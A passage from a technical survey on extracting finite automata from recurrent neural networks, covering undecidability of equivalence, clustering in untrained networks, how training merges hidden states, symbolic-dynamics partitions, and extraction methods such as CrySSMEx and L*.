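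The proof uses a known construction in which a network simulates an arbitrary computer program and stores the program's memory in the digits of the network's hidden values. One neuron stays at 0 until the program halts. While it is 0, the network assigns the same weights as a one-state automaton that stops with probability one half after each symbol. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether a program halts for all programs. No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, because the distance is zero exactly when they are equivalent.

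Limiting the length of the strings makes it possible in principle to compare the network with the automaton, but this still takes a great deal of computation in the worst case. Marzouk and de la Higuera have a more favourable result for networks whose weights form a proper probability distribution. An algorithm can decide whether such a network and the automaton ever differ by more than a given amount on a single string, because after enough strings the remaining probability is too small to matter. The problem is NP-hard when string length is limited (no known method solves all cases quickly), and the same holds for LSTMs, GRUs and networks of limited precision.

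They left open whether equivalence is also undecidable for sigmoid and tanh networks, and whether an algorithm could tell if a network trained on a regular language has learned a regular one. Their negative results cover whole classes of networks, including networks built to simulate a program. These simulations need hidden values of unlimited precision, so the slightest noise would break them. The results don't prevent us from proving that a particular network contains a particular automaton, as the table for the one-neuron memory does.

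### Every computer is finite

One might reply to Kolen that the problem disappears on a real computer, which stores each hidden value in a fixed number of bits. The network then has only finitely many hidden states, so it is a finite automaton even if it is chaotic. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof that simple ReLU networks and GRUs of finite precision are equivalent in power to deterministic finite automata.

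Every network run at finite precision is a finite automaton, but this doesn't help anyone understand a network. Ten 32-bit neurons have 2³²⁰ possible hidden states, or about 10⁹⁶, and the automaton with these states is just the network written out as an impossibly long table. Because this holds for every such network, we also can't use it to determine which ones contain a four-state machine.

Worse, the automaton may describe the number format rather than the network. The doubling map produces one new binary digit at each step, but a computer that stores 0.3 in the usual 64-bit format keeps only finitely many digits. They run out at step 54, when the value becomes exactly 0 and stays there. With more bits, this would happen later. A faithful automaton for this simulation would therefore end in a permanent zero state, which the exact map never reaches from 0.3.

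A robust network, by contrast, computes the same automaton at any precision as long as the rounding error stays below ε, because Casey's definition allows for the worst possible disturbance of size ε and rounding is one such disturbance. For example, the one-neuron memory would still have the same two states if we stored its hidden value to a single decimal place, with errors of at most 0.05. So although finite precision alone makes every network finite-state, a small automaton that stays the same when the precision changes is a property of the network.

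The newer *Metric Automata Theory* examines Mamba, a recent recurrent architecture, on star-free languages, a subclass of the regular languages that excludes counting in cycles. At finite precision, Mamba cannot recognize these languages in general, but it can approximate them, with some ability to handle longer strings, because piecewise linear boundaries can separate its hidden states. Mamba has no such separation for Parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s is even, and it fails at this task in experiments. Both tasks need only finitely many states, and Parity needs just two, so the difference lies in whether the network can keep the states apart rather than in how many it needs.

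## Does training create discrete states, or would any recurrent network show clusters?

Casey proved that a network that robustly behaves like a finite automaton keeps its hidden states in separate regions. Researchers often reason in the other direction, taking clusters of hidden states in a trained network for automaton states that the network has learned. But networks with random weights can show clusters too. *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, 2004) credits Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland with reporting this first, and reports that Kolen used it to argue that clusters are not information-processing states discovered by the network. A cluster in a trained network is evidence of learning only if it was not there before training.

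### Clusters from recent input

Suppose every update is a contraction, so that each input symbol multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most a factor ρ, which is below 1. Take two strings that begin differently but share their last n symbols. When the shared part starts, the two hidden states can be as far apart as the diameter D of the hidden space. From then on the network applies the same updates to both, so at the end

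distance ≤ ρ^n · D

With ρ = 0.5 and D = 2, two strings that share their last five symbols produce hidden states within 0.0625 of each other, however the strings began. Hidden states therefore group by recent symbols without any learning, and longer shared endings give tighter groups.

Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* that updates are contractions in networks with small weights and a squashing activation function such as the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the updates are contractions if the recurrent weights stretch every difference between hidden states by less than a factor of four. Training usually starts from small random weights, so most networks begin with contractive updates.

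A network with one hidden neuron and a linear update shows how convincing such clusters can look:

h' = h/3 + 2x/3

The input x is 0 or 1, and h stays between 0 and 1. After a 0, h is at most 1/3, and after a 1 it is at least 2/3, so the middle third stays empty. The second-to-last symbol splits each cluster in two. For example, strings ending in 00 lead to values between 0 and 1/9, and strings ending in 10 to values between 2/9 and 1/3. Each earlier symbol splits the clusters again. An analyst who asked for two, four or eight clusters would find clear gaps between them. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* mathematically analyzes such fractal patterns in networks with small initial weights.

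These clusters even pass tests we would expect a learned automaton to pass. If the readout accepts when h is above 0.5, the two outer thirds satisfy Forcada's conditions for a two-state automaton that remembers the last symbol. The two regions stay separate under noise up to about 0.11 per step, and the grid procedure returns the same two-state machine for every q of 2 or more. So neither robustness to noise nor agreement between grids shows that training created the states.

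Contraction doesn't guarantee gaps, though. With h' = h/2 + x/2, which is the doubling map run backwards, the newest symbol becomes the leading binary digit of h. The hidden states after a 0 can therefore lie anywhere in the lower half of the interval and those after a 1 anywhere in the upper half, with no gap between them. K-means would still return as many clusters as the analyst asked for. Some networks also don't start as contractions, since Vogt and colleagues found that large random weights can make a network chaotic.

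### What an untrained network can predict

In a contractive network, the influence of earlier symbols gradually fades. Suppose each step shrinks the distance between states by at least a factor of ρ, states are at most D apart, and the readout changes by at most κ per unit of distance. Two strings with the same last n symbols then give outputs that differ by at most κ·ρ^n·D. With κ = 5, ρ = 0.5 and D = 2, a machine that keeps only the last seven symbols reproduces the network's output to within 0.1. A machine that keeps only a fixed number of recent symbols is called a definite memory machine. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén report in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections* that, conversely, networks with small weights can simulate every definite memory machine.

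This limit has an advantage for learning. Hammer and Tiňo proved that, for networks with a fixed contraction factor, some fixed number of training examples is enough to reach a given accuracy and confidence, whatever distribution the examples come from. This is not true of recurrent networks in general.

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková measured how useful the clusters in untrained networks are for prediction. Their networks had 16 hidden sigmoid neurons and random initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. A random matrix of this kind typically stretches differences between states by a factor of at most about 2.3. The sigmoid then shrinks them, so each full update leaves them at less than 0.6 of their original size.

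They ran each network over a training sequence, sorted its hidden states into clusters, and counted which symbol came next after each cluster. They then used these counts, instead of the network's readout, to predict the next symbol. They did this before and after training, ten times for each of two data sets. One was a sequence of 10,000 changes in the activity of a chaotic laser, reduced to four symbols. The other consisted of strings from a context-free language in which each 1 is matched by a later 3 and each 2 by a later 4, with the pairs nested, as in 1243.

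The comparison uses fitted variable-length Markov models, which predict the next symbol from recent symbols and use older ones only where this improves prediction. The scores measure average surprise per symbol. Perfect prediction scores 0, and assigning equal probability to the four symbols scores 1.

| Predictor | Laser | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
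| Clusters of the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Clusters of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |

On the laser data, the untrained network's clusters already give 0.83 of the 0.86 improvement over guessing. An analyst who saw only the trained network would probably have credited training with all of it. Training matters much more for the nested language, where recent symbols are not enough. The best possible score there is about 0.48, and training closed roughly four-fifths of the gap between the untrained clusters' score and that limit.

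These predictors keep the network's own continuous update and use the clusters only to choose a prediction, so they are not finite automata. Hidden states from the same cluster can therefore diverge without causing an error in the model's transitions. Tiňo and colleagues accept that this approach doesn't produce the compact diagram people want from extraction.

One recommendation is to compare every trained network with predictors built from the same network before training. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén add that there is no point in training a network that can't beat this baseline. The baseline is just as useful for deciding whether training created an automaton's states. If an analyst extracts a three-state machine from a trained network and a similar one from the same network with its random starting weights, training did not create the states, though it may have given them useful outputs.

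Parity shows the difference because it depends on every 1 in the string. The strings 10000000000 and 00000000000 have different parities, but in the toy network with ρ = 1/3, their ten shared 0s leave the hidden states only about 0.00001 apart. With more 0s, the distance shrinks towards zero, so no continuous readout can reliably give different answers at every length. A network that solves parity for strings of any length must therefore have stopped being a contraction. It has to keep the hidden states of some strings apart however long their shared ending, as the one-neuron memory does when it holds a set or a reset.

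### Training with noise

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, tried to produce such states by adding noise during training. Their networks had 20 hidden tanh neurons. At each step, the noise added to a neuron's input was the neuron's previous activation multiplied by a random number with a standard deviation of 1.

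This noise has less effect on a neuron's output at the flat ends of the tanh curve. If the neuron's input is 0, a disturbance of up to 1 in either direction can move its output anywhere between −0.76 and 0.76. If the input is 4, the same disturbance moves the output only between 0.995 and 0.9999. Training therefore pushes the outputs of active neurons close to −1 or 1. A penalty on large weights pushes the outputs of unneeded neurons towards 0, where the noise vanishes because it is proportional to the activation.

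Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks on the seven Tomita languages, on parity, on strings that start with b and end with a, and on addition in bases 2 and 4. Every network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training and validation data. In the network for Tomita language 3, only four of the 20 neurons were active, and the hidden states formed eight compact clusters. For any given input symbol, all the points in a cluster moved to the same next cluster. With the clusters as states, the network gave an eight-state automaton, which minimization reduced to the smallest automaton for the language, with five states. A network for base-4 addition had six active neurons and 14 clusters.

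They then added random noise to the hidden states and found that the network returned to its clusters within a few steps. They also tested 20 networks per language on strings of a million symbols, although no training string had more than 100. The networks trained with noise made no errors on the two languages shown. LSTMs began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on Tomita language 3, and much earlier on the language of strings that start with b and end with a.

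Oliva and Lago-Fernández conclude that these states are not a product of artificial quantization. The evidence is good in the networks they show, because the clusters are so compact that any sensible partition would find them. It is less clear how much of the clustering is due to the noise. For a noise-free network, they show only a histogram of one typical neuron, whose activations cover the whole range from −1 to 1. In the long-string test, they compare their networks with LSTMs, which differ in both architecture and training. A better control would have been the same 20-neuron network trained without noise and tested in the same way.

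They report no untrained control either, but one of their languages compensates for this. To decide whether a string that started with b is acceptable after a million symbols, the network must still remember the first symbol. Even a contraction that shrank differences by only 0.1 per cent per step would reduce them by a factor of more than 10⁴³⁴ over a million steps, so clusters based on recent input cannot explain this result. Tomita language 3 is a weaker test. Once a string has broken the rule it can never become acceptable, so on most random strings of this length the network only has to stay in a rejecting state.

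### Compression after the task is learned

Further training, like noise, can bring hidden states together. Merrill and Tsilivis found that their networks' states became easier to extract when training continued after the networks had mastered the task.

Merrill and Tsilivis trained networks with 100 hidden tanh neurons on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols for each Tomita language. The networks reached perfect accuracy on a development set of longer strings within one or two passes through the data, and they continued training for about 20 more. To extract an automaton, they start with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix of every string in a small sample. They merge two states if the network accepts both or rejects both and their hidden vectors point in almost the same direction. Finally, they minimize the resulting automaton.

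For languages 1 to 6, the number of states before minimization tended to fall during training, despite some sudden increases. For language 6, the network's accuracy was 100 per cent after both two and 20 passes, but the researchers could extract the correct automaton from far fewer strings after 20. They call this implicit merging, because further training seems to remove redundant states without changing the network's decisions.

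The number of states extracted depends on how similar two vectors must be before they merge. Merrill and Tsilivis normally required a cosine of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. When they lowered this to 0.5 for language 2, the method merged too many states and returned a machine that accepted only the empty string. At 0.99 it returned a correct machine with many redundant states, which minimization then removed.

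One explanation they suggest is that the weights grow during training and push the tanh neurons towards −1 and 1. If all 100 neurons were exactly at these limits, two different hidden vectors would have a cosine of at most 0.98. The usual threshold would then merge only identical vectors, so the automaton would match the network's own discrete states. They call this and their other explanations speculative, and did not test them by limiting weight growth.

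Merrill and Tsilivis don't report extracting an automaton from an untrained network. Their comparison of early and late training shows that the state space changes after the task is learned, but not how many of the remaining states were already clusters in the random network. Because they used a fixed cosine threshold, the number of states would also fall if all the hidden vectors gained a large component in the same direction, even without forming separate clusters.

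### From a tree to a parity machine

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) followed this kind of merging from the start of training and proposed a theory of why it happens. Their main task was streaming parity, in which the network outputs 0 if it has read an even number of 1s and 1 if the number is odd. A two-state automaton can do this by switching states whenever it reads a 1.

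Their network had 100 hidden ReLU units and small random initial weights. They trained it for 1,000 passes over all 2,046 binary sequences of one to ten symbols, using stochastic gradient descent, which updated the weights after each batch of 128 sequences, and no regularization. The trained network was accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times the length of the longest training sequences.

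The extraction method uses neither a grid nor k-means:

1. Run the network on every training sequence and treat the hidden state after each one as a separate state.
2. Treat two of these as the same state if the distance between them is below a small cutoff, set at 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the hidden states.
3. Find the transitions by giving the network one more symbol from each state and seeing which state it reaches.
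4. Label each state with the network's output.

The analyst still chooses the cutoff, but the method can return a very large automaton if the hidden states don't coincide. K-means with k = 5 would always sort the states into five clusters, however far apart they were.

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every pass through the data, so their results include the untrained network as a baseline. At first the automaton had few states, because small weights keep the hidden states close together, and its outputs were random. As the network learned, the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training sequence, and the network had memorized the answers. States began to merge around the time the training error reached zero.

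This continued until every transition led to an existing state. The automaton could then process sequences of any length, whereas the tree had no transitions beyond its last level. At the same point, the network's error on longer sequences dropped suddenly at every length tested. The automaton still had many more than two states, but minimization reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

During training, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and in every pair the two sequences required the same outputs for all possible continuations. In parity, this means both had an even number of 1s or both had an odd number. If these pairs all come from the 2,046 training sequences, they are only about a tenth of the pairs that could have merged without causing an error. This explains why the automaton kept so many redundant states.

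The cutoff did not change during training, so the number of states would also have fallen if all the hidden states had moved closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe checked for this by measuring the average distance between hidden states, which never decreased. Some pairs merged while the hidden states as a whole spread out. An untrained contractive network instead clusters all strings with similar endings, whether or not they need the same output.

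### Why hidden states merge

Hidden states in a 100-dimensional space are unlikely to meet by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe consider two nearby states that should both produce the same output, but only one does. Moving the other state towards it usually reduces the error, because a continuous readout gives similar outputs for nearby states. Gradient descent can therefore pull the two together even though the training objective doesn't explicitly reward having fewer states.

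Training can also remove the error by making the readout flatter between the two states, so that the distance no longer matters. Whether they merge depends on which happens first. Let d be the distance between the states and s the average steepness of the outputs between them, measured as output difference per unit of distance. (The average is a root mean square over N continuations, the training sequences that pass through these states.) If the two states need the same outputs for every continuation, the equations imply that

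d² − K·s²

stays constant during training. K is N times the learning rate of the hidden states divided by the learning rate of the outputs. As training reduces the error, d and s both shrink until one of them reaches zero. If d gets there first, the states merge. If s does, they remain apart as redundant states with the same outputs.

Suppose d starts at 0.1, s starts at 0.2, and the ratio of the learning rates is 0.2. With one continuation, K·s² is 0.008, which is less than d² = 0.01, so training stops with the states still about 0.045 apart. With two continuations, K·s² is 0.016, so the distance reaches zero first and the states merge. More data favours merging because every continuation moves the same two hidden states, while in the theory each continuation's output is a separate function.

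If the two states need different outputs, they can't merge. In the example with two continuations, the distance between two sequences of opposite parity would grow from 0.1 to about 0.94. The model is a linear approximation for nearby states, so we shouldn't take the 0.94 literally, but it predicts that training will separate the two states.

Van Rossem and Saxe also relate merging to the initial weights. Let G be the average factor by which an update shrinks distances in the untrained network, m the length of the shorter of the two sequences, and n the length of the shortest continuation. The condition for merging is then roughly

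C < N · G^(n−m)

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In their training data n can be 0. If G is 0.1, adding a symbol to both sequences makes G^(−m) ten times larger, while N falls only by about half. Longer sequences should therefore merge more easily, and in the experiment mergers occurred only when both sequences were longer than a certain length.

G plays the same role here as ρ in the contraction bound. Small weights make an untrained network group strings by their recent symbols, and they also bring hidden states close enough for training to merge them. Clustering before training is therefore not evidence of a learned automaton, but it may help the network learn one.

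The simplest version of the theory doesn't explain why the tree appears first, because in that version two states with the same required outputs can only move closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore extended it to let the two states move at different speeds. A longer sequence passes through the recurrent weights more often, so its hidden state should respond faster to a change in them. It can then move away from the other state before the two come together. In the experiment, pairs with a larger difference in length were indeed more likely to separate before merging.

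The theory treats hidden states and outputs as if training could adjust each of them freely, although the network computes them all with the same weights. It considers only two states at a time, and it can't predict how much data a network will need because the constant C is unknown. Van Rossem and Saxe did check the linear approximation, and found that for pairs that merged, the neglected second-order term was at most a tenth of the first-order term.

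The theory might also explain the compression that Merrill and Tsilivis found. An output counts as correct if it falls on the right side of a threshold, so a network with perfect accuracy can still have errors in its exact output values, which further training can reduce. However, Merrill and Tsilivis used a different training method, and no one has shown that the same equations describe their networks.

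### When training leaves the tree in place

Training did not always produce a finite automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Every network learned its training sequences, but with too little data or initial weights that were too large, the automaton remained a complete tree. These networks were right about half the time on sequences of 100 symbols, no better than guessing. With more data or smaller initial weights, accuracy rose abruptly to 100 per cent.

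This is the most informative control in any of these studies because the networks on both sides of the boundary have the same architecture and zero training error, but only those on one side contain a small automaton. An extraction method that chose its partition by agreement with the training data might return the parity machine for all of them, which would be wrong for the networks that had only memorized the data.

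Van Rossem and Saxe also argue that the learned automaton is guaranteed to be correct if the training data include all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states the task needs, but the guarantee also depends on the size of the learned automaton. Parity, for example, needs two states. An automaton can branch as a tree for the first two symbols, label every sequence up to that length correctly, and then never change state again. After 11, it wrongly stays at "even" when it reads another 1. By the bound for distinguishing two automata, training on all sequences of up to ten symbols rules out errors on parity if the learned automaton has at most ten states after minimization. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity result does not depend on this argument, because they minimized the automaton and tested the network directly on long sequences.

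### Other tasks and transformers

Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments on tasks defined by random automata with one to seven states to see whether parity was a special case. They report similar results throughout and show one example in detail. Replacing ReLU with tanh made no qualitative difference, and neither did adding a jump to the readout, although merging became less regular.

All the evidence here that training creates automaton states comes from networks with at most 100 hidden units on tasks that a small finite automaton can solve. Most of these tasks are regular languages, and the addition tasks only require the network to remember a carry. Tiňo and colleagues used a context-free language and data from a laser, but they measured prediction and did not test whether hidden states merged. None of these experiments shows that a network trained on ordinary text would form discrete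 states.

Van Rossem and Saxe also looked for merging in a transformer, which has no recurrent hidden state and uses attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence. They trained a single-layer transformer to subtract numbers modulo 96. Its hidden vectors showed no clear merging, even as the network began to generalize, but its attention patterns first separated and then merged, much like the hidden states of the recurrent networks.

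The transformer result depends heavily on the distance threshold the researchers used to count states. They treated two vectors as the same state if their distance was below 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. Throughout training, a much larger threshold produced a single state, and a much smaller one produced a separate state for every input.

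## Can the partition be derived from the network instead of chosen by the analyst?

Van Rossem and Saxe had to decide how close two hidden states must be to count as one, even though they used neither a grid nor a fixed number of clusters. In principle, this decision is unnecessary, because once the input symbols and the readout are fixed, every hidden state belongs to exactly one information-processing state, and these states divide the hidden space into regions. But finding the regions requires comparing outputs for every possible future input, and an analyst can test only finitely many strings. A sensitive network may also have infinitely many regions.

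Mathematicians have met a similar problem in symbolic dynamics, which describes continuous systems by sequences of symbols. They have defined what makes a partition good but have no general method for finding one.

### Partitions that lose nothing

A generating partition, such as the doubling map's cut at 1/2, loses no information, because its infinite symbol sequences identify almost every starting state.

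A Markov partition instead requires the map to be one-to-one on each cell and to stretch each cell over whole cells only. The cells that can come next then depend only on the current cell, so a diagram with one node per cell produces exactly the sequences that occur. For the doubling map, the cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 give a Markov partition, but the cut at 3/4 does not, because the upper cell stretches over the range from 1/2 to 1, which includes only part of the lower cell.

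A generating partition need not lead to a finite automaton. Suppose an observer of the doubling map keeps the cut at 1/2 and adds another at 1/√2, about 0.707. The partition is still generating, because adding a cut loses no information. But 1/√2 is irrational, so repeated doubling never returns it to a point it has already visited. Each new point puts a new limit on which sequences can follow, and no finite automaton can keep track of infinitely many limits.

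A network can have more than one generating partition, since adding cuts to a generating partition gives another. An analyst who requires a generating partition therefore avoids losing information, but still has to choose among machines of different sizes and even different classes.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Experimenters who study chaotic systems often record only whether a measured quantity is above or below some threshold. They can see what this loses by measuring the topological entropy, the rate at which the number of possible symbol sequences grows with their length. Shalizi (2009), in *Symbolic Dynamics*, describes it as the question of how many different things a process can do.

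The doubling map has an entropy of 1 bit per step, and an observer who places the cut at 1/2 measures exactly that. Moving the cut to 5/8 lowers the measured entropy to about 0.90 bits, because the sequence RLLR can then never occur. With the cut at 3/4 it is 0.81 bits, and at 7/8 it is 0.69.

These four values fall steadily, but Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, found that measured entropy does not generally fall steadily as the threshold moves away from its correct position. The curve resembles a devil's staircase, with flat stretches at many different heights, and a threshold further from the correct position can give a higher entropy than a closer one. An analyst who moves the threshold in small steps until the entropy stops rising could therefore get stuck on a flat stretch or move the wrong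 way. Bollt and colleagues conclude that an arbitrary threshold can severely misrepresent the system.

Their companion paper, *What symbolic dynamics do we get with a misplaced partition?*, points out that a good partition is hard to find for many chaotic systems. Its boundaries are generally not the simple lines a threshold produces. The grid procedure has the same limitation as a threshold, since it can cut the hidden space only at fixed values of single neurons.

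### States made from histories

Crutchfield and Young took the measured symbols as given and derived the states from them. They put two past sequences in the same causal state if both give the same probabilities for every possible future sequence. This is like minimizing an automaton, except that it compares probabilities instead of accept-or-reject decisions. For a given source of symbols, the causal states are unique, so the analyst does not choose their number.

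They do depend on the symbols, and the doubling map shows how strongly. Suppose the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With the cut at 1/2, every history leaves the next symbol equally likely to be L or R, so there is one causal state. With the cut at 3/4, the probability of another R depends on how many Ls have come since the last one:

| Symbols since the last R | Probability that the next symbol is R |
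|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| L | 0 |
| LL | 1/4 |
| LLL | 1/6 |
| LLLL | 1/5 |
| LLLLL | 3/16 |

The probabilities approach about 0.191 but never repeat, so this observer needs infinitely many causal states. (The three-state machine for the same cut gives only the possible sequences, not their probabilities.) But the later values are so close together that an analyst with a finite record would merge them and report only a few states.

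So causal states remove one arbitrary choice but not the choice of measurement. Jacobsson makes this point when he compares Crutchfield and Young's work with his own. They assumed a fixed translation from the system's states to symbols, whereas his algorithm keeps revising it.

### Splitting what behaves differently

Jacobsson's algorithm is called CrySSMEx, short for Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor. It begins with the coarsest possible partition and refines it only where the network's behaviour requires it:

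1. Record the network at work, noting each hidden state, the input symbol, the output and the next hidden state.
2. Treat the whole hidden space as one region.
3. Look for regions whose recorded hidden states disagree. If they give different outputs for the same input symbol, group them by output. If the outputs agree but the states move to different regions, group them by next region. (Where several input symbols reveal a disagreement, use the one with the greatest uncertainty.)
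4. Split each such region by assigning its hidden states to the nearest group average, and split again if any of them end up with the wrong group.
5. Merge regions that the recorded data cannot tell apart, even if they are far apart in the hidden space.
6. Repeat from step 3 until each region has only one output and one next region for every input symbol recorded there.

The toy network that rejects 000 shows the idea. Its output depends only on the current hidden state, so we can use the variant from *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* (Jacobsson, Frank and Federici), which assigns outputs to states rather than to transitions. A long enough recording contains five hidden states: 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.

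| Round | Regions | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0} | Some accept and some reject |
| 1 | {1, 0.7, 0.4}, {0.1, 0} | On 0, only 0.4 moves to the rejecting region |
| 2 | {1, 0.7}, {0.4}, {0.1, 0} | On 0, only 0.7 moves to the region of 0.4 |
| 3 | {1}, {0.7}, {0.4}, {0.1, 0} | None |

The algorithm stops with the correct four-state automaton without anyone choosing q or k. Its splitting steps resemble those of minimization, but they act on the network's hidden states rather than on a machine already extracted with a grid. A difference hidden within a coarse region can therefore still be found later, as long as it appears in the recording.

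Jacobsson tested the algorithm on 100 networks, each with two state neurons, that predicted the symbols of strings a^n b^n, with n from 1 to 10. For every network, it produced an eleven-state machine that gave the same outputs as the network on the recorded strings. The grid of Giles and colleagues typically needed at least 40 intervals per neuron to match a network, and the resulting machines had between 25 and 70 states.

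The number eleven depends on the recording as well as the networks. On the toy network that matches a's with b's, the algorithm would separate one more count in each round. If the recording never went beyond ten unmatched a's, the algorithm would stop at eleven states, one for each count from zero to ten. If the recording went up to twenty, the algorithm would stop at 21 states. Similarly, when Jacobsson used longer strings, the machines for some networks seemed to grow indefinitely.

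The eleven-state machines also came in two types, one for 90 of the networks and another for the other ten. Jacobsson suspects that the networks' dynamics differ but leaves the question open. With only ten strings of each length instead of 200, the algorithm could loop, undoing in one round the splits it had made in another.

Missing data also cause difficulty in step 5. Suppose the recording contains no evidence against merging region A with B, or B with C, but shows that A and C differ. Jacobsson's original version leaves all three apart, while the variant by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici merges all three. An algorithm's designer can therefore decide how to treat B without the user seeing that choice.

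### A small machine from an untrained network

Jacobsson also applied CrySSMEx to an untrained network with 1,000 state neurons and small random weights. He recorded its response to 10,000 random inputs, classifying the output only as rising, falling or unchanged. After six rounds, the algorithm returned a 19-state machine that reproduced all the recorded outputs.

A grid would have been impractical here, since even q = 2 gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. But because the weights are small, the 19 states presumably just summarize recent symbols. So even a partition that follows a network's behaviour does not show that training created the states.

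Jacobsson describes CrySSMEx as free of parameters, meaning the user does not set a resolution or number of clusters. He says the user must still supply the recording and a rule for turning the network's outputs into symbols, and he doubts that anyone could infer this rule from the system alone. If the rule assigned the same symbol to every output, the algorithm would stop immediately with one state.

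The language experiment by Jacobsson and colleagues illustrates such a rule. Their network predicted the next word of simple English sentences from a vocabulary of 30 words. To get output symbols, they took the word with the highest activation and kept only its class, such as noun or plural verb. The early machines were easy to read and showed that the network nearly always predicted "that" after a noun. When the algorithm stopped after 38 rounds, the machines were more accurate but very hard to read. Jacobsson and colleagues explain that a sentence often has several grammatical continuations, and it takes many states to describe exactly which one the network ranks highest. A rule that accepted any grammatical continuation might have made some of those states unnecessary.

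### The same algorithm on a chaotic system

Jacobsson then tried a system for which he expected no deterministic machine to work. The quadratic map has one variable and no input:

s(t+1) = a · s(t) · (1 − s(t))

Depending on the constant a, the system settles to a fixed point, repeats a cycle or behaves chaotically. For each value of a, he discarded the first 100,000 steps and recorded the next 100,000. The output symbol was + if s had increased, − if it had decreased and 0 if it had not changed.

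The algorithm finished quickly when the system was not chaotic. It needed one state for a fixed point. At a = 3.5, the system repeats a cycle of four values, but the outputs alternate between + and −, so two states were enough. At a = 3.839, the system repeats three values with the outputs + + −, which takes three states.

For six chaotic systems, with a between 3.7 and 4, the algorithm kept splitting regions. The number of states grew exponentially from round to round, and it grew faster for larger a. At a = 4, the computer ran out of memory at round 15. The extra states did help, because later machines usually predicted more symbols correctly before their first mistake. But the number of states per correctly predicted symbol also grew exponentially. (A larger a does not always mean more states, since three were enough at a = 3.85.)

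Kolen's first argument applies here even though the algorithm has no arbitrary grid. The algorithm derives its regions from the system's behaviour, but each round of splitting only postpones the error. With enough memory, it would eventually have stopped, because 100,000 recorded steps contain only finitely many differences. The resulting machine would have been deterministic, but mostly a copy of the recording.

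The experiment's threshold is also misplaced. The map increases s when s is below 1 − 1/a, so for a = 4 Jacobsson's symbols correspond to a cut at 3/4. A generating partition would cut at 1/2, where the map peaks. With the cut at 3/4, an increase always follows a decrease, and the number of possible sequences grows by about 0.69 bits per step instead of 1. Jacobsson notes that 0.5 is the more common choice and recommends repeating the experiments with it. The exponential growth would probably remain, but the machines would be different.

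### Splitting only when there is a conflict

CrySSMEx splits a region whenever the recorded hidden states in it behave differently on the same input. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses the partition only to check an automaton built by another method.

Weiss and colleagues build the automaton with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a regular language from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, which can be answered by checking whether the network accepts it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which string it fails. No one can answer this second question directly for a trained network, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with one they get by partitioning the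 hidden space coarsely.

They explore both automata together, one symbol at a time. A conflict arises when two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. For example, in the toy network that rejects 000, a coarse region might contain the hidden states for both 0 and 00, which are 0.7 and 0.4. The proposed automaton treats these strings as different because adding another 0 should lead to acceptance for 0 and rejection for 00. They can settle the conflict by running the network on 00 and 000.

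- If the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, the proposed automaton was right to separate them. The partition is too coarse, and the method splits that region so that 0.7 and 0.4 fall on different sides.
- If the network disagrees with the proposed automaton on either string, L* receives that string as a counterexample and revises its automaton.

The toy network accepts 00 and rejects 000, so the method splits the region. If the exploration ends without a conflict, the method returns the automaton from L*.

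L* creates two separate states only when the network has produced different outputs for the same continuation. If the extracted automaton has n states, the network therefore has at least n information-processing states, however badly the partition was drawn. With the grid procedure, however, an unrepresentative vector can produce states that correspond to nothing in the network.

The method can still stop too early. For the toy network, L* first proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything, since the network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1. If the partition also starts with a single region, the two automata agree and the search ends immediately. To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues make the first split of the hidden space much finer than the conflict requires. The analyst therefore still has to choose how fine to make that split and how long to run the search.

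The time limit matters for a network with infinitely many information-processing states. For the toy network that matches a's with b's, no proposed automaton is correct, and given a fine enough partition the search can always find another conflict. The automaton the researchers have when time runs out is therefore incomplete, though its states all mark real distinctions. Weiss and colleagues found the counterexamples useful in themselves, because they exposed mistakes in networks that had scored almost perfectly on their test sets. In Marzouk's comparison, the most successful method was of this kind.

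### Regions that come with the weights

A different approach is to build a network whose equations already divide the hidden space. A ReLU is off for negative inputs and on for positive ones. If a network uses only ReLUs and linear units, its update is exactly linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off. The set of ReLUs that are on can then serve as the symbol for the current region.

In *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) limit the number of such regions by making nearly all the units linear. A network with P ReLUs has at most 2^P regions, however many linear units it has. They train these networks to reproduce a system's behaviour from measurements taken over time, and the trained networks then run without input.

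A one-dimensional example shows why such regions can be a good choice. The tent map rises with slope 2 from 0 to 1/2 and then falls with slope −2. A single ReLU is enough to produce it:

x → 2x − 4 · max(0, x − 1/2)

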